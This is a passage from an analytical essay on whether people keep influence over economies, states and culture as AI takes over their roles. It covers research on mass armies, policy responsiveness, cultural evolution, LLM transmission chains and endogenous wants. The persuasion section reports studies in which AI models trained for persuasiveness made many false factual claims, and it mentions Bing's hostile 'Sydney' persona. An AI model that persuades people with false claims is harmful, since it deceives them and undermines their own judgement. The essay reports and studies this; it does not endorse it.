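Oil states can also treat their citizens generously. Kuwaitis pay no income tax on their wages and receive free schooling and health care. In Barry's terms, people there may have considerable success but little decisiveness.

### Mass armies

The need for soldiers has also risen and fallen. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that the large increase came with railways, which made it possible to move and feed far more men. Many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, whose government called up the whole nation in 1793, but the study found little sign of a lasting change in the scale of mobilization at that point. In the late twentieth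 century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made huge armies less useful, and armies shrank.

The demand for soldiers varied for reasons that had little to do with what people wanted. If people's influence rose and fell with that demand, that would be good evidence that being needed gives people influence. But *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* explains the size of armies, not how it affected people's political influence, so that effect needs separate evidence.

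In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers twenty countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage found that governments imposed very high taxes on the rich mainly when they fought wars with mass armies. The top rate of US income tax, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. They argue that when a state conscripts the poor to fight, people think it fair that the rich should pay. Democracy alone had a much weaker effect. Governments might instead have taxed the rich because wars are expensive and the rich have the money, but Scheve and Stasavage reply that governments fought costly wars with smaller armies in earlier centuries without taxing the rich in this way.

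It is harder to say whether mass armies also brought political rights. Several countries gave more people the vote during or just after the First World War, but the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised enormous armies without giving soldiers any say in government. Black Americans fought in both world wars while most of those in the South could not vote. The number of democracies rose sharply in the last quarter of the twentieth century, when armies were shrinking. This does not refute Duvenaud, because states still needed workers and taxpayers then, but it suggests that people may suffer little harm when states stop needing them for one purpose but still need them for others.

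### Average citizens and American policy

In a democracy, people's wants are supposed to affect policy directly. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

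Taken alone, the views of middle-income citizens predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page included middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups in one model, the coefficient for middle-income citizens dropped to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens mostly get what they want when the affluent happen to want it too.

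Several political scientists disagreed. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) used simulations to show that the method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Their views are so similar to those of the affluent (the correlation is 0.78) that it is hard to separate the two statistically. The model also explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien 2017) found that majorities of the two income groups took opposite sides on only 185 questions in the same data, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those.

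Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that the rich and the middle tend to rank policies in much the same order, even where the rich support a given policy more. A government that listened only to the rich would therefore still give the middle much of what it wanted. Gilens, asking whether the middle is decisive rather than just successful, replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that people who get their way only when others agree with them have no protection when the agreement ends.

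The coefficient of 0.03 estimates only what would happen if middle-income citizens changed their minds while affluent citizens and interest groups did not. The inputs reply concerns people as a group, and when opinion changes, it often changes at every income level. In Gilens and Page's data, the government made about 30 per cent of the changes that a bare majority of the public favoured and about 43 per cent of those that four-fifths favoured. This is only a correlation, and a modest one, but it suggests that policy responds slowly to broad shifts in what Americans want, with a strong bias toward leaving things as they are.

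### Whose inputs counted

Even if the critics of Gilens and Page are right, people's inputs have been very unequal. Markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that rice had become far too expensive for rural labourers, although the supply had fallen only slightly. Historians still dispute how bad the shortage was, but the labourers' need for food barely affected the market because they had no money to spend. The drug industry shows the same bias on a larger scale. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues (2002) found that of the 1,393 new drugs companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999, only 16 were for tropical diseases and tuberculosis.

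The inputs reply does not require equal influence, so even an economy run entirely for the richest tenth would satisfy it. But the reply would then be a poor warning to everyone else, who would have little influence left to lose. Premise 2 is more interesting if outcomes have depended on large numbers of people, and the evidence for that varies by input. It is weakest for the policy preferences of average citizens, stronger for spending, at least among people with money to spend, and fairly strong for labour and obedience where people could withhold them, as strikers and civil servants did during the Kapp Putsch of 1920.

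Labour is also spread more evenly than wealth. The poorer half of American households own less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth, but most of their adults can work and threaten to stop. If economies and states no longer needed that work, these households would have little else to bargain with, unless they came to own some of the machines that replaced them.

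## How human minds select what culture keeps

Workers and taxpayers influence outcomes partly because they can refuse to work or pay taxes. People also influence culture through what they notice, remember and repeat. A joke that nobody finds funny soon disappears without anyone deciding to get rid of it.

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as anything people learn from one another, such as recipes, beliefs, tools and manners. These things vary, people copy them, and some versions last longer than others. Culture evolves much as genes do, except that people can choose what they copy and change it on purpose.

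### Improving, choosing and misremembering

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the field in the 1980s, distinguished several ways people change what they pass on. In guided variation, someone learns a practice, adjusts it by trial and error, and teaches others the result. A cook who finds the family soup too salty uses less salt, and her children learn the milder recipe. In biased copying, people choose among versions that already exist, as when the cook tastes three neighbours' soups and copies the best. They may also copy people of high status or do whatever most others do. *Sex ratios and gender norms* cites research on both habits. Guided variation can improve the soup even if every household makes the same salty version, but biased copying can't, because there is no better version to copy.

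The French anthropologist Dan Sperber put more weight on what he called attraction. People usually rebuild a story from memory rather than repeat it word for word, and different people tend to change it in the same direction. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) explains that an attractor is a theoretical device for describing which versions these changes are most likely to produce. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had seen this decades earlier, when he asked English students to retell a Native American story. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. Attraction can also keep a story stable. According to *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, a legend that already suits human minds can pass from teller to teller very accurately.

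In each of these processes, human thinking is an input to culture. With different tastes or memories, people would have kept different soups and stories, although none of the cooks or storytellers planned the result. But human minds can also preserve things people don't want, such as advertising jingles that many would gladly forget but can't.

### Boats and platforms

Some cultural selection happens without anyone choosing what to keep. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* gives the example of the Polynesians who sailed long distances to settle uninhabited islands. Crews with better boats probably survived more often and so passed on their designs. Alain made the same point about the fishing boats of Brittany.

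Lee found Alain's remark in a 2008 paper by Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich, who had compared canoes from different Polynesian islands. If the sea selects canoes, it should act on the hull but hardly at all on the carvings. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that the decoration does seem to have changed more randomly than the structure. But the effect of the sea is hard to separate from biased copying, since builders may have kept to certain hulls because they trusted them. A builder who sees a boat take on water will probably change the next one before anybody drowns. Human judgement therefore did some of the selecting, though mostly in the direction that the sea would have enforced anyway, because islanders could not have kept a leaky hull for long even if they loved it.

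Facebook, Lee's other example, is more like the carvings, because people did much of the selecting. A feature that users ignored was unlikely to last, however well it worked. Users' influence was limited because the company decided which features to offer and advertisers paid for them. Lee adds that Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so it partly shaped some of their tastes.

### How harmful a culture can become

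Kulveit and colleagues think culture's need for human hosts has protected people in two ways. Useful practices, such as money and methods of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ones could also spread, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion, but Kulveit and colleagues call the harm "naturally bounded" because a culture that severely damaged its hosts tended to disappear when they lost out to other communities.

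In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, in his summary, believed in no violence and no sex. They fit his claim only loosely, because only their spiritual elite had to be celibate, and a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed them. The Shakers, an American sect that required all its members to be celibate, fit it better. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now.

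This limit still allows a great deal of harm. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for the better part of a thousand years, breaking bones and leaving many women in lasting pain. The communities that did this still raised children and brought in harvests, so they did not die out. *A gene–culture co-evolutionary perspective on the puzzle of human twinship* attributes the persistence of footbinding and female genital cutting to frequency dependence, which means that the advantage of following a practice depends on how many others follow it. Where nearly every family bound its daughters' feet, a family that refused might find no husband for its daughter. Parents could all have wished to stop and still carried on, like the shopkeepers who cannot close on Sundays. (Marriage may not be the whole explanation, since *Economic correlates of footbinding* finds that the custom was also closely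 linked to economic conditions.)

Bad medicine can also last simply because people copy their neighbours' remedies. Copying takes much less effort than testing every remedy oneself, and it works well enough to be worth doing. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* describes the spread of ineffective and unsafe treatments as a side effect of this habit.

The claim by Kulveit and colleagues is therefore plausible only as a limit on extreme harm, roughly the point at which a community can no longer sustain itself. That limit doesn't depend on what the victims want. A sect that forbids all its members to have children will shrink whether or not they like the rule. In Barry's terms, this protection is closer to luck than to influence. People's influence over culture comes from what individuals improve, choose and remember.

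The protection could still matter a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems might one day keep an ideology going by themselves. The ideology could then ruin its human followers and survive.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition between cultures stopped correcting bad norms long before AI. Three hundred years ago, he writes in *Our Big Oops* on Overcoming Bias, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which often faced war, famine and disease. When one went wrong, its neighbours quickly replaced it. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and, in his view, into a single elite world culture. Rich and peaceful societies hardly ever die, so their norms can drift a long way before anything corrects them.

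Hanson thinks differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure left, and they take centuries to have an effect. He expects small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to eventually dominate the world. At that rate a group grows about a thousandfold in two centuries, though few trends last that long.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a less fertile culture, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on what people value, and the history of footbinding shows that a culture can reproduce itself very well while treating people badly.

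Hanson's history bears on premise 3 of the inputs reply whether or not the drift is bad. If he is right, little of the protection that came from competition between communities is left for AI to remove. AI could still take over the choosing and remembering that people do now. Those may even matter more in a rich society, where people can keep a custom just because they like it. Hanson also mentions that human-level AI might strengthen selection again, but only if AI systems were free to develop cultures independently of human ones, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that independence.

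### Stories passed from machine to machine

Experiments can partly answer whether machines would select differently from people. In a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game, one participant reads a text and rewrites it, the next rewrites that version, and so on. Psychologists have long used these chains to study what kinds of content people preserve.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five of these experiments with an early version of ChatGPT. The model summarized a story, then summarized its own summary, then summarized that. Like people, it was better at preserving gender stereotypes, social information, bad news, threats and biological oddities than other material. In one story, a man took an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping her or robbing her. The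 model mostly resolved such ambiguities negatively. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these biases to the model's training text, which people with the same biases had already selected.

Even then, the match was imperfect. The model preserved gossip better than other social information, but people in the original experiment had not. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also found that people invent more than ChatGPT does.

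Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, of fifty steps, with six models that newer ones have since overtaken. They started from twenty texts by people and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then measured properties such as length, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line:

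final value = I + s × initial value.

If the output of each chain becomes the input of the next, the values approach I/(1 − s), as long as s lies between −1 and 1. When I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, this limit is 0.5. A text that starts at 0.9 ends the first chain at 0.58 and the second at 0.516, while a text that starts at 0.1 ends them at 0.42 and 0.484. The difference between the two texts has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.032.

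Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. For the inputs reply, s itself matters more, because it estimates how much the final text depends on what a person wrote at the start. The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The attractors were weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they were free to continue it. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. The final texts also varied with the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten them and GPT-4o mini to lengthen them.

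When people retell a story in a chain, they can also erase what the first teller said, as Bartlett's students did with the canoes. But the outcome then depends on the minds of the later tellers, whereas in a chain of machines it depends on how a company trained its model.

More recent models still show strong attraction. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of a hundred steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating each chain a hundred times. One began with a news story about library repairs that contained 26 pieces of information. On average 8.8 survived, and most of the loss happened in the first twenty steps. The name of the town always survived, while hedges and percentages usually vanished within a few steps. They also wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of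 assertiveness, the versions started 4.8 points apart and ended 0.6 apart, at a moderate level of confidence.

In another of their experiments, a person announced a change of job in an angry, anxious, disgusted, joyful or hopeful tone. Anger and anxiety survived in more than 90 per cent of chains, but disgust survived in only 4 per cent and mostly turned into hope. When Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to write a final version for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that stayed anxious fell from 96 to 27 per cent. This shift away from negative emotion is very different from the preference for bad news that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found. People who read texts from the ends of the chains rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well.

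Some of these losses come from the instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to share "the important parts", which encourages cutting. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which chains of models seemed to pass on rumours accurately. Without the instruction to be accurate, the meaning drifted significantly faster. It is also unclear how people would have done on the same tasks. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which studies how models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it, leaves open whether human chains would show the same pattern.

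Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, gave people and machines the same task. A chain of six people or six copies of GPT-4 Turbo, working in turn, planned, wrote, reviewed and revised each short story. Judges who did not know who had written each story rated the machine stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human ones 4.35. But the machine stories were far more alike. On a measure of how much stories from the same prompt differ in meaning, the human stories scored 0.53 and the machine stories 0.19. Two separate machine chains produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

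This comparison is a little unfair because it used six copies of one model but six different people. A mixture of models would probably have produced more variety. But a few popular models serve hundreds of millions of people, so the lack of variety may be realistic. Li and colleagues also found that one human planner at the start of an otherwise automated chain made the stories more diverse without making them less creative. The planner's influence lasted through all the later machine stages.

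### How much machines already write and choose

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Before 2022, the figure was close to zero. They sampled more than five million pages and corrected for errors in the AI-detection software. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

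That estimate covers all pages, old and new. Among newly published English-language articles, the marketing firm Graphite put AI's share at about half in 2025, and Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite's later counts stayed roughly level until early 2026. Another study they cite detected AI in only about 9 per cent of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers.

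Counting pages that contain AI text exaggerates its effect on readers. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites, such as small business sites, but on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central ones. A page that nobody reads has little effect on human culture, although it may still end up in the next model's training data. The estimate also counts pages that a person wrote and AI only revised.

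Some of the language models' wording has reached human speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, 2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in recordings of academic talks and podcasts after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a model had polished. Speakers without such scripts were themselves copying words from a machine.

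Machines are also starting to select what culture keeps. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, with one described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. If shops and editors let models make such choices, a style could spread because models select it, even if human readers don't prefer it.

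Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of culture that machines help preserve. Sydney was a moody, sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so human minds did much of the selecting.

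### A machine that shares human tastes

Suppose a future model selected stories as people now do, favoring gossip and danger to the same degree. Readers might notice no difference if it took over all the writing and editing.

But if readers later grew tired of stories about danger, human storytellers would notice or share their boredom and tell other stories. A model that had learned the old taste from old text would keep producing stories about danger. Acerbi and Stubbersfield's result is therefore reassuring about what machines might preserve, but it does not show that living people would still have any influence over it.

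In practice, companies retrain their models on newer text and on what users say they prefer, so changes in human taste can still influence the models. But if earlier models write more and more of the new text, the training data will contain less information about what people have come to like.

A model that favors different content than people do might be better for them in some ways. Few people would regret that toxicity disappeared from the chains in Perez and colleagues' experiments, and a model that stopped repeating gender stereotypes would improve on many human storytellers. But disgust can be a sensible reaction to cruelty, and people who seldom read anything that disgusted them might be slower to object to a new custom as cruel as footbinding.

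## The objection that human wants are themselves manufactured

People can get used to almost anything around them. Readers who rarely see a disgusting story may start to prefer mild ones, and a company that retrains its model on their clicks would then be giving them what they want. Critics of markets worried about this kind of circle long before language models existed. Economists call a want endogenous when it comes from the same markets, media or institutions that are supposed to respond to it. If a soap company creates the desire for its soap, that desire looks like another of its products, and the customers seem to have contributed nothing of their own.

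Put as an argument, the objection has four steps:

1. A want is a human input to a process only if it originates outside that process.
2. Markets and media produce the wants that they satisfy.
3. Therefore these wants are outputs of markets and media, and people supply no independent input through them.
4. People cannot lose an input that they never supplied.

Someone who makes this objection can accept that outcomes never needed anyone to steer them and still conclude that humanity has nothing to lose. The objection applies most directly to wants, but it extends to consent, because Hume traced obedience to opinion and other people can shape opinion too. It hardly applies to labour, because a van driver's work delivers the parcels regardless of where the driver's wants came from.

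Premise 1 is false as it stands. Wheat that a farmer keeps back as seed is an output of one year and an input to the next. In the same way, a taste for tea that came from an advertisement still changes what a café orders. How the customers came to want tea makes no difference to Woodward's test of dependence.

But the premise is partly right. Suppose a tea company could set its customers' taste exactly. The café would still order what its customers liked, but the company would have decided what they liked, and the customers would do little more than pass its choice on to the café. For wants to count as a human input in a sense that matters, some part of them has to come from the person rather than the seller. Whether they count therefore depends on how much of premise 2 is true, and the writers who defend some version of it mean very different things.

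### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known version in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, there is every reason to find him the goods. But if the man created the demons himself, and his efforts to calm them only stir them up, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

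Galbraith thought that rich economies create new wants in two ways. The passive way is through example. When a family buys a new car, the neighbours start to want one, so the same purchase satisfies one want and creates another. The active way is through advertising and salesmanship, whose central purpose is "to create desires". He called this the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on output. He expected it to grow as societies became richer, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he wants food, but people who are far from physical need may not know what they want until someone suggests it. He concluded that economists could no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, since they may just have more wants to satisfy.

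Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He fully accepted the first part of the argument, writing that innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that a learned want is therefore unimportant. Nobody felt a need for novels before anyone had written one, and Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself". If Galbraith's reasoning were sound, literature would be worthless, along with music, painting and nearly everything else people value about civilization.

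Hayek also accused Galbraith of conflating two claims. The first, which Hayek accepted, is that what producers make is one of the many things that influence what people want. The second, which doesn't follow from it, is that a particular producer can deliberately determine what particular consumers want. Every producer tries to, but so do its rivals, and their uncoordinated efforts are together only one part of the surroundings in which people form their tastes. Even a consumer who heard from only one producer would, Hayek thought, soon learn more from the example of other consumers. He conceded that if producers could deliberately determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

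For the inputs reply, Hayek has the better argument. A want that someone learned from a neighbour can still be that person's own, and can still affect what shops stock. Galbraith's conclusion was about welfare, and a contrived want may still influence what an economy produces even if satisfying it does little good. But Hayek's answer relies on the facts of his own time, when many sellers pulled people in different directions and people took much of their taste from one another.

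### The revised sequence

In *The New Industrial State* (1967), nine years after *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith made a claim that threatens the inputs reply more directly. Economics textbooks describe what he called the accepted sequence, in which instructions flow one way, from the individual to the market to the producer. He argued that large corporations had partly reversed it, and he called the result the revised sequence. A company that spends years and huge sums developing a car can't risk leaving its sales to chance, so it controls its prices and works to manage what its customers buy and even what they believe.

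Galbraith acknowledged that small firms still followed the accepted sequence and that customers of large firms could still refuse to buy, as they did with the Edsel, a Ford model that failed in the late 1950s. He thought the two sequences "exist side by side in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction". Anyone with enough will could escape the influence of advertising, but he thought it unlikely that enough people would do so to disrupt the management of consumers as a whole.

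His own description of that management shows customers having more influence than he suggests. When sales slip, he writes, a firm changes its advertising, its design or the product itself, and keeps testing until a new formula gets a response. The firm thinks up the formulas, but customers' reactions determine which one it keeps. Users selected Facebook's features in a similar way. Customers could not demand a car that nobody had designed, so they influenced firms mostly by rejecting what was offered.

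His son James Galbraith defends the theory in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*. Critics had pointed to the Japanese cars that took customers from American manufacturers in the 1970s. The younger Galbraith answers that competitive markets had nothing to do with it, since one planning system was intruding on the territory of another. That may be a good defence of the theory of the corporation, but it is a weaker defence of the idea that corporations decide what people want, because the American manufacturers had all the means of persuasion that the elder Galbraith described and many of their customers still bought Japanese cars.

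### Institutions that shape people without trying

A want can also be endogenous even if nobody set out to create it. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviews research on how markets and other economic institutions affect what people value, and lists five ways they do so. Institutions frame choices, so people may treat a service differently when they buy it than when they receive it as citizens. Paying people for something can change their own motives for doing it. Institutions affect which norms survive, for instance by changing how much people benefit from a good reputation. They also set the tasks that people spend their days on, and influence how children and adults learn from others. Bowles admits that few of these effects have evidence that would convince a determined sceptic.

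Tasks have perhaps the most surprising effect. In a 1960s experiment, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks, then asked them about apparently unrelated matters. In less than four hours, without mentioning family or society, they had changed the participants' opinions on subjects ranging from how best to organize a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. The psychologist Leon Festinger described a similar change in a factory worker who becomes a foreman. Giving orders clashes with the opinions he held on the shop floor, so he soon adopts the opinions of other foremen.

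Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent. The linguist William Labov studied changing speech in Philadelphia and concluded that people get their basic way of speaking from friends and competitors, and hardly at all from teachers or radio announcers. Research from the 1950s likewise found that personal contact did more than advertising to make people switch brands of food or soap.

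Conformity can even hold a whole population to a want that serves it badly. In a model that Bowles presents, traits spread partly because they benefit the people who have them and partly because they are common. Suppose that everyone has either want x or want y, and let p be the share of people with want x. The population can settle where

ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = benefit of y − benefit of x,

where α is the weight of conformity relative to benefit, σ is the strength of the pull toward the commoner want, and k is the share at which that pull favours neither. If α and k are both 0.5 and σ is 1, then 80 per cent of people can go on having want x even though y would benefit them by 0.3 units more. Markets affect such results by changing the benefits, the people whom each person meets, or how much they copy one another.

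Bowles concludes that economists cannot coherently evaluate an institution by the wants of the people in it while ignoring its effect on those wants. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that markets serve people well, but less of a problem for premise 2 of the inputs reply. If people get most of their tastes from friends, rivals and workmates, then their wants come mainly from other people, whose own wants and judgements are also human inputs.

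### Wants that adjust to what is possible

In an old fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox as his model of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983. He is criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the right arrangement is the one that best satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them. The fox's preference changes without his awareness. Nobody has manipulated him, and he hasn't trained himself to be content, as a Buddhist might.

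The preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes* points out that people whose wants adapted without limit would be satisfied whatever anyone did. In Barry's terms, they would have complete success but no decisiveness. Suppose that a railway company closes a town's station over the residents' protests, and ten years later most of them say they would rather drive. A survey would find that the town has the transport it wants, even though the residents' wants adapted to the closure. It might find the same in a town where the company closed the station because everybody already preferred driving.

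This exposes a difficulty in how Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment". If people had learned to like whatever an economy produced, it would satisfy them, and so count as well aligned, even if they could no longer influence it. The inputs reply avoids this difficulty because it is about whether the economy depends on people. The town's transport would still depend on its residents if their wanting trains again could get the station reopened.

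### Lukes on power over what people want

No one is to blame for the fox's resignation, but a person's resignation sometimes benefits somebody else. Steven Lukes, who co-wrote the criticism of "systematic luck", made this central to his theory of power in *Power* (1974). Political scientists had first studied power by looking at who wins open disputes. Critics added that power also includes keeping a dispute off the agenda. Lukes argued that both groups had overlooked a third dimension, in which the powerful prevent a grievance from arising by shaping what people want and believe. He wrote in a 2012 encyclopedia entry that they may do this without intending to, or even without acting.

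Lukes holds that one party has power over another when it affects them in a way contrary to their interests. He therefore needs to say what people's interests are when their wants are unreliable. He defines interests as what people would want if they were able to make the choice. Only they can show what that is, by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy", independently of the power in question, for example through democratic participation.

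It is often hard to tell whether power has shaped what people want. The anthropologist James Scott studied slaves, serfs, prisoners and people at the bottom of caste systems, and found that much of their apparent acceptance was a performance. In private they complained, mocked their masters and looked for ways around them. If Scott is right, domination often stops people from acting on their wants without changing those wants. But Lukes mentions other cases, such as women in India who, according to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, suffered violence at home and had few chances to learn a skill, yet had no sense that anyone was wronging them.

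People who say that human wants are manufactured often have in mind Lukes's kind of power, which misleads people about their interests. But on his theory, those people would have wanted something else without that power. They have lost an input that they could have had and might get back, which counts against the conclusion that nobody has anything to lose. The French philosopher Michel Foucault's view supports the objection better. He held that power forms the individual in the first place, so there may be no earlier set of wants to recover. Even on that view, the people whom power has formed can differ from one another, resist and change their minds, and outcomes can depend on what they do.

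Lukes also considered whether rational persuasion is a form of power, and answered "both yes and no". Persuasion causes someone to think what they otherwise would not, but the person accepts the reasons freely, so the reasons seem to have made the difference rather than the persuader. Lukes saw no way to resolve this. For the inputs reply, it means that changing someone's mind does not necessarily remove an input, because thinking is one of the inputs and the person may have used it in deciding whether to agree.

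### How far persuasion moves people

Galbraith and Lukes relied mostly on argument and example. Researchers have since measured the effects of deliberate persuasion on a large scale and found that most traditional kinds are weak.

Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected American sales of 288 brands of consumer goods. The median elasticity, or percentage change in sales for a 1 per cent change in advertising, was about 0.014, so doubling the median brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1 per cent. For roughly two-thirds of the brands, they could not statistically distinguish the effect from zero. They also concluded that more than 80 per cent of the brands were spending too much on advertising at the margin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms manage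 demand at will.

These figures don't refute everything Galbraith wrote. They measure the effect of a little more advertising for one brand among many that already advertise. Galbraith also thought that advertisements for cars, detergents and cosmetics together amount to propaganda for goods in general, which keeps people working and spending. Comparisons between brands can't detect an effect that all the advertisements share.

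Political campaigns seem to do no better than soap companies at persuading people. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in the United States, including nine of their own, in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact sometimes worked when it came months before the election, but the effect had faded by election day. It also seemed to work in unusual cases, such as when a candidate held a very unpopular position and the campaign put great effort into finding the voters who would mind.

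Longer conversations can do more. In a separate experiment in Miami, canvassers talked with people for about ten minutes and asked them to recall times when others had judged them for being different. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that these conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Few campaigns can afford many conversations like this, but AI systems have made them cheap.

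In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report the largest test so far of political persuasion by AI. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, a conversation moved people about 9 points on average toward the position the model argued for. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the effect rose to about 16 points, and to 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people still showed a little over a third of the original effect.

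Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Training for persuasiveness worked, and so did instructions to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. But the more persuasive versions were also less accurate, and in the most persuasive setting about 30 per cent of the factual claims were wrong. Lukes's distinction is hard to apply here because people were responding to what looked like reasons, as they do in rational persuasion, but many of those reasons were false.

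In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested how conversations with AI models affected voters' views of candidates in real elections. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

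Changes of mind can also last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with an AI model that argued against them. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not risen again two months later.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, whereas most people ignore most political messages. The experiments also measured opinions rather than purchases or votes, and an opinion about a policy may be easier to change than a lifelong taste. On the other hand, the models are no longer the best available, and each participant had only a short conversation. The results make it implausible that anyone today can set people's wants at will, but they give little reason to trust that persuasion will stay as weak as television advertising.

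### A small model of wants and messages

No experiment measures how much of what a person wants would remain after years of influence in both directions. A simple model can show what the answer depends on, though its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that a person's want is a mixture of their own disposition and the message they receive, and that the message is a mixture of what the person currently wants and what the sender is aiming for:

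want = (1 − a) × disposition + a × message

message = r × want + (1 − r) × sender's aim.

Here a is how strongly messages affect wants, and r is how closely the sender follows what people already want. Both lie between 0 and 1. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for the want gives the level at which it settles:

want = [(1 − a)/(1 − ar)] × disposition + [a(1 − r)/(1 − ar)] × sender's aim.

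The two weights in square brackets always add up to 1. For example, suppose a person would want two burgers a month if left alone, and a restaurant chain would like them to want ten. With a and r both at 0.5, the chain's first message is six, halfway between two and ten. The person's want then rises to four, halfway between two and six. The next message is seven, and the next want is 4.5. The want levels off at about 4.7, with a weight of two-thirds on the person's own disposition.

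To see whether the want still depends on the person, suppose their disposition changes and they would now want five burgers if left alone.

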